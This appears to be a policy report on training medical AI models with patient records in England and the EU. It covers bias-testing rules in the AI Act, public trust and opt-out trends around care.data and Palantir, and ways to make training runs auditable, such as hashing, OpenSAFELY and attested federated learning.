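The EU's AI Act of 2024 addresses this conflict with an exception for high-risk systems, which include many AI medical devices. Developers of these systems may use sensitive data such as ethnicity where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be adequate. They must also limit access to the sensitive data, not share them with other parties, record why they needed them, and delete them once they have corrected the bias. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the exception to other AI systems.

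These conditions are sensible for a single test, but a developer that deletes the ethnicity data after testing the first version of a model will need the data again to test the next one. A hospital or secure environment that already holds patients' ethnicity for their care could keep it separately, test each new version and give the developer only the results.

The exception also doesn't help when nobody collected the data. French hospitals don't routinely record ethnicity, so the company with the lung cancer model couldn't test for ethnic bias on their X-rays even with permission. English records include ethnicity more often, but *Exploring spillover effects following surgical de-implementation* reports that only 81.7% of the patients in a large set of linked GP and hospital records had an ethnicity code in 2023. For the other 18%, a developer would have to ask the patients or guess their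 ethnicity, and guessing from names or postcodes could introduce a new bias into the test.

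## What the public accepts and what damages trust

The number of patients in England who have opted out has grown mostly in sudden jumps, each during a public row over a data scheme. Developers who want complete records therefore have a practical as well as an ethical reason to care what patients think.

Trust is an attitude patients have towards an organisation. An organisation is trustworthy if it deserves that trust, for instance by keeping records secure and being honest about how it uses them. The philosopher Onora O'Neill has long argued that institutions should aim to be trustworthy, not just trusted. People can trust an organisation whose safeguards are inadequate. UK Biobank's volunteers, for example, had little reason to be suspicious while its platform lacked output checks. Opinion polls measure only trust, so a good result isn't evidence that the safeguards work.

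### Care.data and the social licence

Patients may also reject a lawful use of their records. Sociologists and ethicists say such uses lack a social licence, meaning a community's approval for an activity, beyond legal permission. *The social licence for data-intensive health research* traces the term to the American sociologist Everett Hughes, who wrote about the professions in the 1950s. The term later became common in mining, where companies needed the approval of local people as well as a permit.

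Carter, Laurie and Dixon-Woods (2015), in *The social licence for research*, applied the idea of a social licence to care.data, a scheme to extract GP records across England for planning, research and other purposes. The scheme had a legal basis in the Health and Social Care Act 2012. It didn't ask patients for consent, because the NHS would normally use the data in anonymised form. According to *Liminality and the Limits of Law in Health Research Regulation*, the NHS sent leaflets to 26.5 million households, but they weren't addressed to individual patients and didn't mention care.data by name. After loud objections from patients and doctors, the NHS suspended the scheme in February 2014, within weeks of its launch, and the government abandoned it in 2016.

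Carter and colleagues argue that the scheme's assurances were inadequate, that it broke with the traditional role of GPs, and that people weren't sure it served the public good. *Community views on the secondary use of general practice data* notes that a GP may know a patient for many years and hold information about several generations of the patient's family, so people who support research on hospital data may not feel the same about GP records.

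The weakness of the idea of a social licence is that nobody issues one, so an organisation can't check whether it has one. A missing licence is easy to diagnose after a scheme has collapsed. But the idea explains why complying with the law didn't protect care.data, and what patients do and say gives some warning of when another scheme might collapse.

### Opt-outs since 2014

During the care.data row, patients could use one form to register two objections, the Type 1 opt-out and the forerunner of today's National Data Opt-out. medConfidential has compiled the totals from official statistics, which first appeared in 2016. Almost everyone who registered one objection also registered the other, so the 2.7 million objections in the 2016 figures represent about 1.5 million people.

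| Date | National opt-outs | GP (Type 1) opt-outs |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 1.23 million (2.2%) | 1.46 million (2.6%) |
| July 2018 | 1.60 million | |
| Before the 2021 surge | 2.77% | |
| After the 2021 surge | 4.97% | |
| March 2025 | 3.46 million (5.6%) | 2.0 million (3.3%) |
| 23 June 2026 | 5.7% | |

Opt-outs surged in 2021 when the NHS announced General Practice Data for Planning and Research, a new collection of GP records. Understanding Patient Data (2026), using figures from Tazare and colleagues, reports that more than 1.3 million people opted out in one month. The government postponed the scheme without setting a new date.

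National opt-outs roughly doubled that year, but Type 1 opt-outs rose by only about a quarter, even though they are the ones that stop a practice from sending records. medConfidential says this is because the NHS clearly signposted only the national opt-out. If so, many people who were angry about the GP scheme chose an option that did less than they wanted, and the opt-out counts partly reflect which form was easier to find.

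Large collections of patient records don't always provoke opposition. The NHS started gathering GP records for pandemic use in 2020, and medConfidential notes that national opt-outs fell slightly between March 2019 and June 2020. Patients may have accepted the collection because its purpose was urgent and limited, though many were preoccupied with other concerns.

The reaction to the UK Biobank listings in April 2026 was also muted. Understanding Patient Data reports that "small numbers" of participants withdrew, but gives no count. It found no matching rise in national opt-outs. This is weak evidence about patients in general, because UK Biobank's participants had volunteered for research and many had taken part for nearly 20 years.

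### Palantir and the opt-outs of 2026

The latest rise in opt-outs concerns the NHS Federated Data Platform, which connects data held by different NHS organisations for tasks such as scheduling appointments. NHS England awarded the contract in November 2023 to a group led by Palantir, an American software company (Powell, 2026, *What's happening with the NHS Federated Data Platform?*). The dispute over the platform has affected the data available for research, even though the platform isn't for training clinical models on patient records.

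The health innovation minister, James Frith, told MPs in August that mistrust of Palantir could make people less willing to share data. *Health minister says mistrust of Palantir is pushing NHS patients to opt* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that his letter gave figures of about 20,000 opt-outs when the NHS announced the platform in 2023 and another 60,000 in the previous four months. Those 60,000 people are about 0.1% of England's population and average 15,000 a month, compared with more than 1.3 million in one month of 2021. The letter overstated the 2021 surge by giving the earlier opt-out rate as below 1%, when it was already 2.77%.

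Much of the media coverage was about a real failure of transparency, so Frith was too kind to the programme in blaming the rise on media interest and not on anything the programme had done. *NHS England admits it hid Palantir’s access to patient data* (Stan, 2026) reports that in July NHS England admitted its paperwork had failed to disclose that Palantir staff could see identifiable patient data.

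Understanding Patient Data's *Health data in the headlines* (2026), based on research by the consultancy Portland, examined 1,329 articles published between March 2025 and June 2026 and classed 84% of those about Palantir as negative. Its claim that outlets focused on risks reach 110 times as many people as those focused on benefits is misleading, because it compares all visitors to national news sites with all visitors to healthcare trade sites, whatever they read there. The national outlets published 222 negative articles and 150 positive ones, a much smaller imbalance.

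A minister confirmed in April that the National Data Opt-out doesn't currently apply to the Palantir platform, according to Parallel Parliament's *NHS* (2026), and NHS England classes the platform's work as direct care. So if a woman opts out to avoid Palantir, her record stays on the platform but may be missing from a university's cancer dataset that she would have been happy to join. Stanciuc (2026), in *Palantir NHS data platform*, reports that 44,000 people have taken the more direct route of filing objections under data protection law.

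In November the government decided to keep Palantir until 2029 and to start a new tender in late 2027 (Stan, *UK to end Palantir's NHS contract in 2029, not now*, 2026). Doctors' Association UK, which campaigns against the contract, called this a missed opportunity to start ending the company's involvement in the NHS, and argued that giving Palantir such a large role had undermined patients' trust (DAUK, *Palantir*, 2026). A Commons committee had asked ministers to drop Palantir's Federated Data Platform, citing mistrust among the public and doctors, as well as NHS England's acknowledgement that it lacked evidence for the claimed benefits (Healthcare Management, *Government urged to drop Palantir's Federated Data Platform*).

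### What people say about training models

Understanding Patient Data polled 1,279 UK adults from 14 to 18 May 2026 and found that 35% supported using patient data to develop AI and digital tools, compared with 45% for research and 43% for planning services. This is the closest recent British figure on model training, but "digital tools" covers much more than clinical models, and people who didn't express support weren't necessarily opposed. Training a model for research could be described as either research or AI development, so a developer's choice of words may affect how people respond.

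The same poll found that about 35% supported the use of AI tools to free up time for doctors and nurses. The numbers match, but this question was about using AI in care rather than training it on patient records. People may support either use without supporting the other. For example, a patient might let researchers train a model on her old scans but want a human to read her next one.

Recent American polls mostly cover AI used in care. *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* (Yam, Pasquini and Kikuchi, 2026) reports on a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 US adults from 22 to 28 June. In the survey, 72% thought it extremely or very important for a doctor to tell them about using AI in their care, and 63% wanted more say over whether this happens. Of the half of the sample asked about particular tasks, 81% wanted to be told if AI analysed their scans (Pew Research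 Center, 2026). The published results include no question about training a model on patients' records.

A poll for Ohio State University's medical centre found that 42% of Americans were open to AI in their care, down from 52% in 2024 (HealthDay, *Americans may be losing trust for AI in health care*, 2026). In an Ipsos survey for the publisher Wolters Kluwer, people were less willing to use AI for healthcare if it needed their personal data (Vaidya, *Data privacy concerns could hold patients back from using AI*, 2026). The second survey is closer to the question of training data, but giving a chatbot your test results to get an answer is different from letting a hospital train a model on them.

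### Experiments on purpose, user and consent

If someone dislikes a drug company using her records for marketing, an ordinary survey can't show whether she objects to the company or to the marketing. Researchers can find out by varying the user and the purpose separately.

*Public Preferences About Secondary Uses of Electronic Health Information* (Grande et al., 2013) reports a survey in which 3,336 US adults rated their willingness to share records on a scale from 1 to 10. Willingness was 1.55 points lower for marketing than for research, and 0.80 points lower for a drug company than for a university hospital. Whether the data included genetic information made little difference. Grande and colleagues concluded that people care most about what their records are used for.

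The purpose mattered more than who used the data only because marketing was one of the purposes tested. The only other purpose compared with research, improving the quality of care, lowered willingness by 0.51 points, a smaller effect than that of who used the data. The comparison without marketing roughly matches the situation of a hospital deciding whether a university or a company should train the same diagnostic model.

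A second American experiment, reported in *The Importance of Purpose* (Grande and colleagues, 2014), also tested the effect of consent. Consent raised ratings of appropriateness by about one point out of 10, but people still rated research without consent (5.65) above marketing with consent (4.52).

The largest European experiment, *Public preferences for electronic health data storage, access, and sharing* (Patil et al., 2016), asked 20,882 people in 27 EU countries to choose between systems for storing health records. Access for drug companies put them off most (a coefficient of −0.82), followed by access for academic researchers (−0.53) and health insurers (−0.43). Surprisingly, respondents objected more to researchers than to insurers, perhaps because they were choosing a system for their own records, where an insurer has an obvious role and a researcher doesn't.

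Viberg Johansson and colleagues (2021) also varied the safeguards and choices in *Publics' Preferences for Sharing Health Data*, which analysed answers from 1,967 people in Britain, Sweden, Norway and Iceland. The most important factor was whether people were told about the sharing, and respondents preferred being able to opt out over being asked for consent. Predicted acceptance ranged from 14% under the least popular combination of conditions to 85% under the most popular. Answers to a poll question about data sharing in general could therefore vary widely, depending on the conditions respondents imagine.

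These four experiments suggest that marketing or a similar purpose does the most damage. If the purpose is medical, telling people about it and choosing the right user probably matter more than asking each person for consent. None of the experiments described training an AI model, and the American ones are more than ten years old, so the ranking may have changed.

### Whether people object mainly to companies

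In the May 2026 poll, 46% supported the NHS working with universities on patient data, 42% with drug companies and 35% with technology companies. The difference between universities and drug companies is barely larger than the poll's margin of error of about three points, but the lower support for technology companies is much clearer.

Understanding Patient Data also cites a 2025 survey by Yen and colleagues, in which 84% found it acceptable to share health information with GPs and hospitals, but only 23% with drug companies and 20% with local councils. People seem less comfortable the further their records go from the doctors who treat them, even when the recipient, like a council, doesn't profit from the data.

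In public discussions that Understanding Patient Data and the Ada Lovelace Institute held for a 2020 report, participants cared less about who got patient data than about whether the deal was fair. They worried that companies would take too much of the value and that outsiders would not see how the NHS made its decisions. This suggests that a hospital could defend a commercial project by publishing the contract and showing what patients get in return.

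In a July 2026 YouGov poll of 2,097 UK adults, 76% said it was unacceptable for US technology firms to handle patients' medical data for the NHS. The campaign group Eko commissioned the poll during the row over Palantir, which probably raised the figure, but the majority is too large to dismiss.

### Whether information and security win people over

Officials often hope that people will support data use once they understand it. The best evidence for this comes from public deliberations, in which a small group spends hours or days learning about and discussing a subject. The National Data Guardian, England's independent adviser on health data, describes one about reforming the opt-out in its *Annual report 2024-25* (2025). Newcomers to the subject had mixed views, but participants who had time to learn about it recognised that the NHS needs comprehensive data. NHS England's *National engagement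 on data* (2025) says the wider programme aimed to build and maintain public trust, so its organisers had a preferred outcome. medConfidential describes parts of the government's engagement as "little more than push polls".

medConfidential cites other polls in which people heard a neutral description of the current rules. About 40% said in 2014 that they would opt out, and nearly 50% did in 2025. These results don't necessarily contradict the deliberation, because the participants learned different things. Someone who hears why a hospital needs complete records has a reason to stay in, while someone who hears how many uses the opt-out doesn't cover has a reason to leave. The National Data Guardian accepts that because of these exemptions the opt-out no longer matches what many people believe it offers. Accurate information about that would probably lower trust, and it should.

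Security matters to people. In the May poll, the most common concerns were access by the wrong people (44%) and data security, including cyber-attacks (40%), ahead of the involvement of companies (30%). There is much less evidence that a secure environment reassures people. In a 2022 survey, only 17% of respondents correctly understood pseudonymisation, so a technical description of the safeguards may mean little to most patients.

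In 2021 three citizens' juries considered NHS data projects from the pandemic. Oswald and Laverty report in *Data Sharing in a Pandemic* that jurors were most supportive of OpenSAFELY, which lets researchers run analyses on GP records without seeing the records themselves and publishes a log of every analysis. Jurors valued its openness as well as its security, so their support doesn't show whether a secure system that kept its projects quiet would have been as popular. The reaction to the Foresight model suggests not, since its secure environment didn't satisfy GPs who had never heard of the project.

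### Why polls, juries and opt-out counts disagree

Small changes in a poll's wording can produce very different results. In a 2024 NHS England survey, 83% trusted the NHS to keep patient data secure, but only 52% were confident in its protections in the May 2026 poll. The second poll included an "unsure" option, which 27% chose. About a fifth gave a negative answer in both polls. Understanding Patient Data reports that 89% of people are comfortable with the use of their health data, but this includes 49% who said it depends on the situation.

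People also opt out much less than their survey answers suggest. In May, 33% of respondents remembered news about Palantir, and 41% of those said it had made them more likely to opt out or stay opted out. That is about 13.5% of everyone asked, but recorded opt-outs rose by only 0.1% of the population over four months. Some people may have meant that they would stay opted out, but most of the gap must come from people who never acted. Low opt-out figures are therefore poor evidence of approval, especially when 36% of respondents didn't know they could opt out.

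Many people wrongly believe they have opted out. In the same poll, 27% said they had, when the national opt-out rate in England was 5.62%. Even if nobody had registered both kinds of opt-out, the combined rate would be only about 9%, so at least two-thirds of that 27% were probably mistaken. This undermines Understanding Patient Data's finding that people who opt out are better informed than average and more confident in NHS security (64% against 52%), because most of the people counted as opting out probably hadn't. Women in the poll also reported fewer opt-outs than men, whereas official figures show more among women.

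Jurors hear from experts and then answer yet another question, which is what the rules should be for everyone. A juror may support an opt-out system and still opt out herself. In the May poll, 41% of those comfortable with the use of their own data said they had opted out. Juries are also too small to represent the country, and most patients will never hear the evidence that changed the jurors' minds. A hospital planning to train a model could ask a jury to help set the terms, then survey ordinary patients on whether those terms would surprise them.

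## Which arrangements leave a training run open to audit

A hospital that makes promises to patients about how their records will be used needs to be able to prove later that it kept those promises. Auditability is the degree to which an authorised outsider can establish what data went into a model, who permitted its use, how it was processed, and what left the system. It depends mostly on what people document during training, because a finished model contains no list of the patients whose records were used to train it. A privacy attack may suggest that a record was in the training data, but it can't prove that a record wasn't.

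### Six questions and the people who ask them

Suppose that in 2034 doctors notice that the French company's lung cancer model keeps missing tumours in younger women. An auditor would ask:

- Which records did the company use?
- Who gave permission?
- What code cleaned the records and trained the model?
- Did the company leave out patients who had objected?
- What left the secure environment?
- Can anyone reproduce the model's accuracy for each group of patients?

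An organisation can answer some of these questions and fail on others. In the dispute over Foresight, everyone knew roughly which records the team had used, but GPs couldn't see who had approved the project. UK Biobank knew which projects it had approved, but not what their researchers had taken off its platform.

A data protection regulator will care most about permission to use the records, patients' objections, and what left the training environment. A device regulator needs to know which records and code were used and how accurate the model is for each patient group. A hospital considering buying the model mainly wants to know whether the accuracy figures hold for patients like its own.

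A patient usually wants to know whether her record was used, but she is in the weakest position to find out. The European Union's health data regulation requires access bodies to publish who received which datasets, for what purpose and with what results, so she can see which projects might have included her. She can also ask the company for any data it holds about her. If the company has only coded records, it may truthfully reply that it can't tell which are hers, and someone with the key linking codes to patients would have to check.

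### What an auditor needs people to keep

An auditor needs a public register of data use to see what a developer promised to do, and access logs to see what it did. The register lists approved projects, and the logs record who entered a system, when, and what they did there. In the European Health Data Space, access bodies will have to publish each application soon after it arrives, and each permit or refusal within 30 working days. They must also publish a report every two years that describes audits of users and gives the number of AI products that companies developed with the data.

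To document which records a developer used, the operator can save a version of the dataset and compute its cryptographic hash, a short string of characters that a standard formula derives from a file. Changing one digit of one patient's blood pressure gives a completely different hash, and nobody has a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. If the operator files the hash with a regulator on the day training starts, an auditor can later check whether a dataset is the one the developer used. The operator should mix a secret random number, called a salt, into the hash calculation, because an outsider could otherwise discover the contents of a small file by hashing guesses and comparing the results.

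The operator can also hash each record separately, hash those hashes in pairs, and repeat until one hash remains. This structure, called a Merkle tree, lets the operator prove that one record was in the dataset without revealing the others. For a million records, the proof needs about 20 hashes, because 2²⁰ is roughly a million.

The auditor also needs the code, including the data-cleaning steps, and the settings and software versions used. Rerunning the code should reproduce a simple risk score almost exactly. For a large neural network, a rerun can be very expensive and may still give different weights, because some calculations vary from run to run. If the weights differ, the auditor can only check whether the new model performs like the old one.

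Checking accuracy for each group requires a retained test set, meaning records that the developer didn't train on and that somebody has kept. It has to be big enough. If the test set includes 60 younger women with lung cancer and the model finds 45 of the tumours, its detection rate is 75%, with a margin of error of

1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25 / 60) ≈ 11 percentage points

With 600 such women, the margin would be about 3.5 points. Nobody can enlarge the test set after deleting the data.

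### OpenSAFELY

The Bennett Institute at the University of Oxford developed OpenSAFELY during the pandemic for research on English GP records, and designed it with audit in mind. A researcher starts by writing code that defines the patients and facts the study needs. According to the institute's *What is OpenSAFELY*, the software then generates random dummy data in the same format, which the researcher uses to write and test the analysis.

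The researcher must publish the code and information about the project online before the code can run on real records, according to the Bennett Institute (2025). The system then runs the code inside the secure environment without showing the researcher any patient's record. It logs every action, who requested it and when. The results go to a tool called Airlock for checking before release.

Anyone can read OpenSAFELY's *Event log*. An entry for 12 September 2025 shows that a University of Bristol project on illness after COVID-19 had finished 836 of its 896 jobs, and gives the name of the person who requested them. The log also includes failed runs, which makes it harder for a researcher to try many analyses and report only the one that worked.

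This gives outsiders an unusually good view of the code and of who ran it, but they can see less of the data. GP records change every day, so the same code would select slightly different records a year later unless somebody had saved a copy of the originals. If the NHS removes opted-out patients' records before the code runs, outsiders can't tell from the published code whether the NHS removed the right ones.

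The design suits a risk score much better than a large model. Clifton Rise Family Practice's *The NHS OpenSAFELY Data Analytics Service*, a notice for patients, explains that researchers can use codes for diagnoses, drugs and test results but not written notes, letters or images. That rules out a model like Lang1 or one that interprets X-rays. A model that predicts the next event from coded records would be possible in principle, but the developer could use random dummy data only to check that the program runs, because the data contain no medical patterns. Tuning the model would require repeated runs on real records, which would be slow, though the log would show every attempt.

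Checking the output would also be a problem. OpenSAFELY's results are mostly tables and graphs, according to the Bennett Institute's *OpenSAFELY booklet 2024* (2024), and a checker can't read a model's hundred million weights the same way.

Other operators could still copy the parts of the arrangement that don't depend on model size. They could log failures, keep people away from the raw records and require developers to submit code before each run. A company that refuses to publish its training code could lodge it with the access body instead. The public would see less, but a regulator could still examine the code.

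### The four arrangements compared

Consent forms can prove who agreed and to what, if the hospital keeps the date and wording of each one. An opt-out system produces only a list of people who refused, so the hospital needs other evidence that it had permission to use everyone else's records. Auditors cannot tell from the forms or the list what happened during training.

A permit is the best evidence of permission because it lists the users, the purpose, the data and the duration. But it describes the data by category and source rather than by individual record, and it describes work that has not yet been done. The access body can fill some of these gaps by demanding information from the company and the hospitals. It must also cooperate, where relevant, with the authorities that supervise medical devices and AI, so a device regulator investigating the lung cancer model should be able to get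 its help.

A secure environment is the best place to record a training run. One operator can save the dataset, the code, the logs and a copy of everything that passed through the airlock, though these records don't show that the project should have gone ahead.

| Question | Consent or opt-out | Permit | Secure environment | Federated training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which records? | No | By category only | Yes, if the operator saves a fixed version | Only hospital by hospital |
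| Whose permission? | Yes for consent, partly for an opt-out | Yes, and in public | No | No |
| What code and cleaning? | No | Only the plan | Yes, if the operator records the code | Shared code yes, local cleaning only hospital by hospital |
| Were objections honoured? | Supplies the list to check against | Sets the date from which new objections no longer count | Yes, with the key and the list of objections | Only hospital by hospital |
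| What left? | No | Published results only | Yes, if the airlock keeps copies | The final model, but not always each update |
| Accuracy by group? | No | No | Yes, while a test set exists | Only if the hospitals keep test sets |

If a training run had a permit and took place in a secure environment, an auditor can therefore check nearly everything about it, provided the operator keeps the right records. To check that the run excluded patients who had opted out, the auditor also needs the opt-out list as it stood when the access body issued the permit. Later opt-outs don't apply to that permit, so access bodies should save a dated copy of the list when they issue one.

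### Why federated training is hardest to audit

In federated training, nobody sees all the data. The coordinator knows what code it sent out, but each hospital selects and cleans its own records. A hospital may forget a cleaning step or leave in patients who opted out. Another might promise to train on all its records but use only half of them to save money.

An auditor would therefore have to visit every hospital, and one with poor records can spoil the whole audit. If each of 20 hospitals independently had a 95% chance of keeping complete records, the chance that all of them did would be

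0.95²⁰ ≈ 36%

Secure aggregation, which protects patients by hiding each hospital's update, makes a training run even harder to audit. In the earlier example, the coordinator learned only that the two hospitals' updates added up to 0.24. That total would look as normal if the small hospital had trained on the wrong patients. Each hospital could keep its own updates and give the coordinator a hash of each one, so an auditor could check them later. The stored updates might reveal details about patients, so they should stay at the hospital.

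### Using hardware to prove what each hospital ran

Guo, Vaswani and colleagues point out in *VerifiableFL* that people currently accept claims about a federated model because they trust the reputations of everyone involved. Their system replaces some of that trust with evidence from chips. Some modern chips can run a program in a protected area where even the machine's administrator can't alter it. The chip can then sign a statement identifying the program, a process called attestation.

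Earlier systems usually attested a program only once, when it started. This shows that a hospital began with the right software, but not what it did in later rounds of training. Attackers have also stolen secrets from protected areas, and with a stolen signing key they could forge signed statements. Guo and colleagues avoid keeping any secrets in the protected software and have the hardware sign a record of every step. Each record contains hashes of the step's inputs, code and outputs.

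An auditor then joins the records of each training step into a chain by matching their hashes. Suppose a hospital trains its copy of the model, adds noise to protect patients, and sends the update to the coordinator. The hash of the trained copy should appear as the input to the noise step, and the hash of the noisy update as an input to the averaging step. If the hospital skipped the noise, that link is missing. If it changed its dataset between rounds, the dataset's hash changes. The auditor can find both problems without seeing any patient records.

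Protection slowed training by less than 10% for five of the six models tested, compared with the same training without it. The smallest model slowed by 29%, because the checks took a fixed amount of time that was large relative to its short training run. An extra step that removed abusive text from the data added a 2% slowdown.

These results don't show that the system would work in a hospital network. The test had four simulated participants, used public text and small pictures, and trained models with at most 137 million weights. The full design also needs a change to the chip's internal software that the manufacturer, AMD, doesn't let outsiders make, so the team imitated that part. Two of the four researchers work for Microsoft, which rents out this kind of protected computing.

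The more basic limit is that a hash proves only that a file stayed the same. If a hospital's file leaves out half its patients, records the wrong diagnoses or contains invented people, the chip will sign the hash just as readily. Somebody still has to compare the file with the hospital's original records. If 1% of the records are false, checking 300 at random gives a

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

chance of finding at least one, however large the dataset is. With a Merkle tree, the auditor can also confirm that each sampled record really belonged to the file used in training. To find patients whom the hospital left out, the auditor has to work in the other direction, starting from a list of admissions and checking whether they are in the file.

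Attestation is therefore most useful for finding out what a hospital did with its data, which an inspector could hardly reconstruct two years later, but it can't replace inspection.

### What the EU's AI Act requires, and when

The AI Act treats an AI medical device as high-risk if device law requires an independent body to assess it, as it does for most software that helps doctors diagnose or treat patients. Article 10 requires the developer to have practices for managing its training and test data. These must include examining the data for bias, and must cover where the data came from, why they were originally collected, and how the developer labelled and cleaned them. The developer must also describe the datasets and the training method in the technical documentation, and keep that documentation for ten years after the product goes on the market.

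The Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically while in use, and developers must generally keep the logs they control for at least six months. These logs could help explain why the lung cancer model missed a particular tumour, but they don't record how the company trained it.

Regulators who supervise products can demand full access to the documentation and to the training and test data, as far as their work requires. Hospitals and patients can't demand this much. But the Act doesn't require a hash, a list of records or a saved copy of the dataset, so a developer could comply with the documentation rules and still leave an auditor unable to check its description of the dataset.

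These duties don't apply to medical devices yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) amended the Act in July, and Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* lists the new date for AI in medical devices as 2 August 2028, a year later than before. A model already on the market by then generally has to comply only if its developer significantly changes its design after that date. However, Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed, which may matter for public hospitals.

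The amendments also let the European Commission exempt a product from particular duties if the law for that type of product protects people equally well. Under another amendment, the exception that lets developers of high-risk systems use sensitive data to detect bias now also covers organisations that use those systems, which helps with audits of accuracy by group. A hospital that buys the lung cancer model could therefore use data on its patients' ethnicity, where strictly necessary and with the same safeguards, to repeat the developer's checks.

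Medical devices may leave the main part of the AI Act before these duties apply. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), a plan to simplify device law, would also move them to the Act's section for products governed mainly by their own laws, where the July amendments have already put machinery. Six European organisations, including trade associations for device makers and drug companies, have asked lawmakers to avoid duplicate rules, as Quotidiano Sanità's *Dispositivi medici con AI. Sei organizzazioni europee chiedono un unico percorso regolatorio* (2026) reports. An association of German testing bodies, whose members have a commercial interest in assessments, warned against the move in September (*EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026)). The European Parliament is due to vote on the device reform in December, according to Redacción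 Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026).

Companies can fairly object if they must prove the same thing twice, but device law has no equivalent of the detailed rules on training data in Article 10 of the EU AI Act. If lawmakers move medical devices out of Article 10's scope without adding such rules to device law, device regulators will have a weaker basis for asking where the data came from.

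The health data regulation's rules on logs would still apply to any model trained under a permit. The Commission's technical requirements for secure environments are due by March 2027, and Lehväslaiho and colleagues wrote their specification partly to inform them. Those requirements would be a good place to mandate hashes and saved code.

### Deleting the data or keeping them for an audit

Suppose the French company gets a three-year permit in June 2029. The permit expires in June 2032, and the secure environment must delete the data by that December. The company starts selling the model in January 2033 and has to keep its documentation until 2043. When doctors notice the missed tumours in 2034, the documentation describes a dataset that no longer exists. The device regulator can demand full access to the training data, but the company can't provide it because it never had a copy it could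 take out of the secure environment.

There are good reasons for the deletion rule. Every extra copy can leak, and patients who were told that a project would last three years might object if their data were kept for 14. If a vague possibility of an audit were enough to justify keeping data, any data could be kept forever.

Access bodies can partly solve this by keeping the formula for recreating the dataset, but they keep it only if the company asks. A company that wants to avoid an audit has no reason to ask, so access bodies should make the request a condition of the permit.

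Even with the formula, the new dataset may differ from the old one because hospitals correct mistakes and replace their computer systems. If the audit needs a new permit, the new dataset will also exclude patients who have opted out since the first permit. A single hash of the whole dataset would show only that something had changed. With a separate hash for each record, the auditor could see that, say, 96% of the records still matched and concentrate on the rest.

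But a list of hashes for individual records is sensitive. Anyone who had the list, the salt and a copy of a patient's record could find out for certain whether the patient was in the training data, which most membership inference attacks cannot do. The access body should store the list and the salt separately and publish neither.

Reproducing the model's accuracy still requires real records, though far fewer than training did. If the company trained on two million patients, the access body could delete their data on time and keep a test set of 100,000 in the secure environment under a separate permit. That permit could last up to 20 years, including its one extension. The company would have to apply for it while the original data still existed, and the test set would need enough patients from small groups for the results to be useful.

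The other evidence is easier to keep because code, permits and hashes of whole datasets contain no readable patient records, and access logs are mostly about the people who used the system. The regulation's one-year minimum for keeping access logs is too short when a permit can last ten years. An operator should keep the logs for as long as the model is in use.
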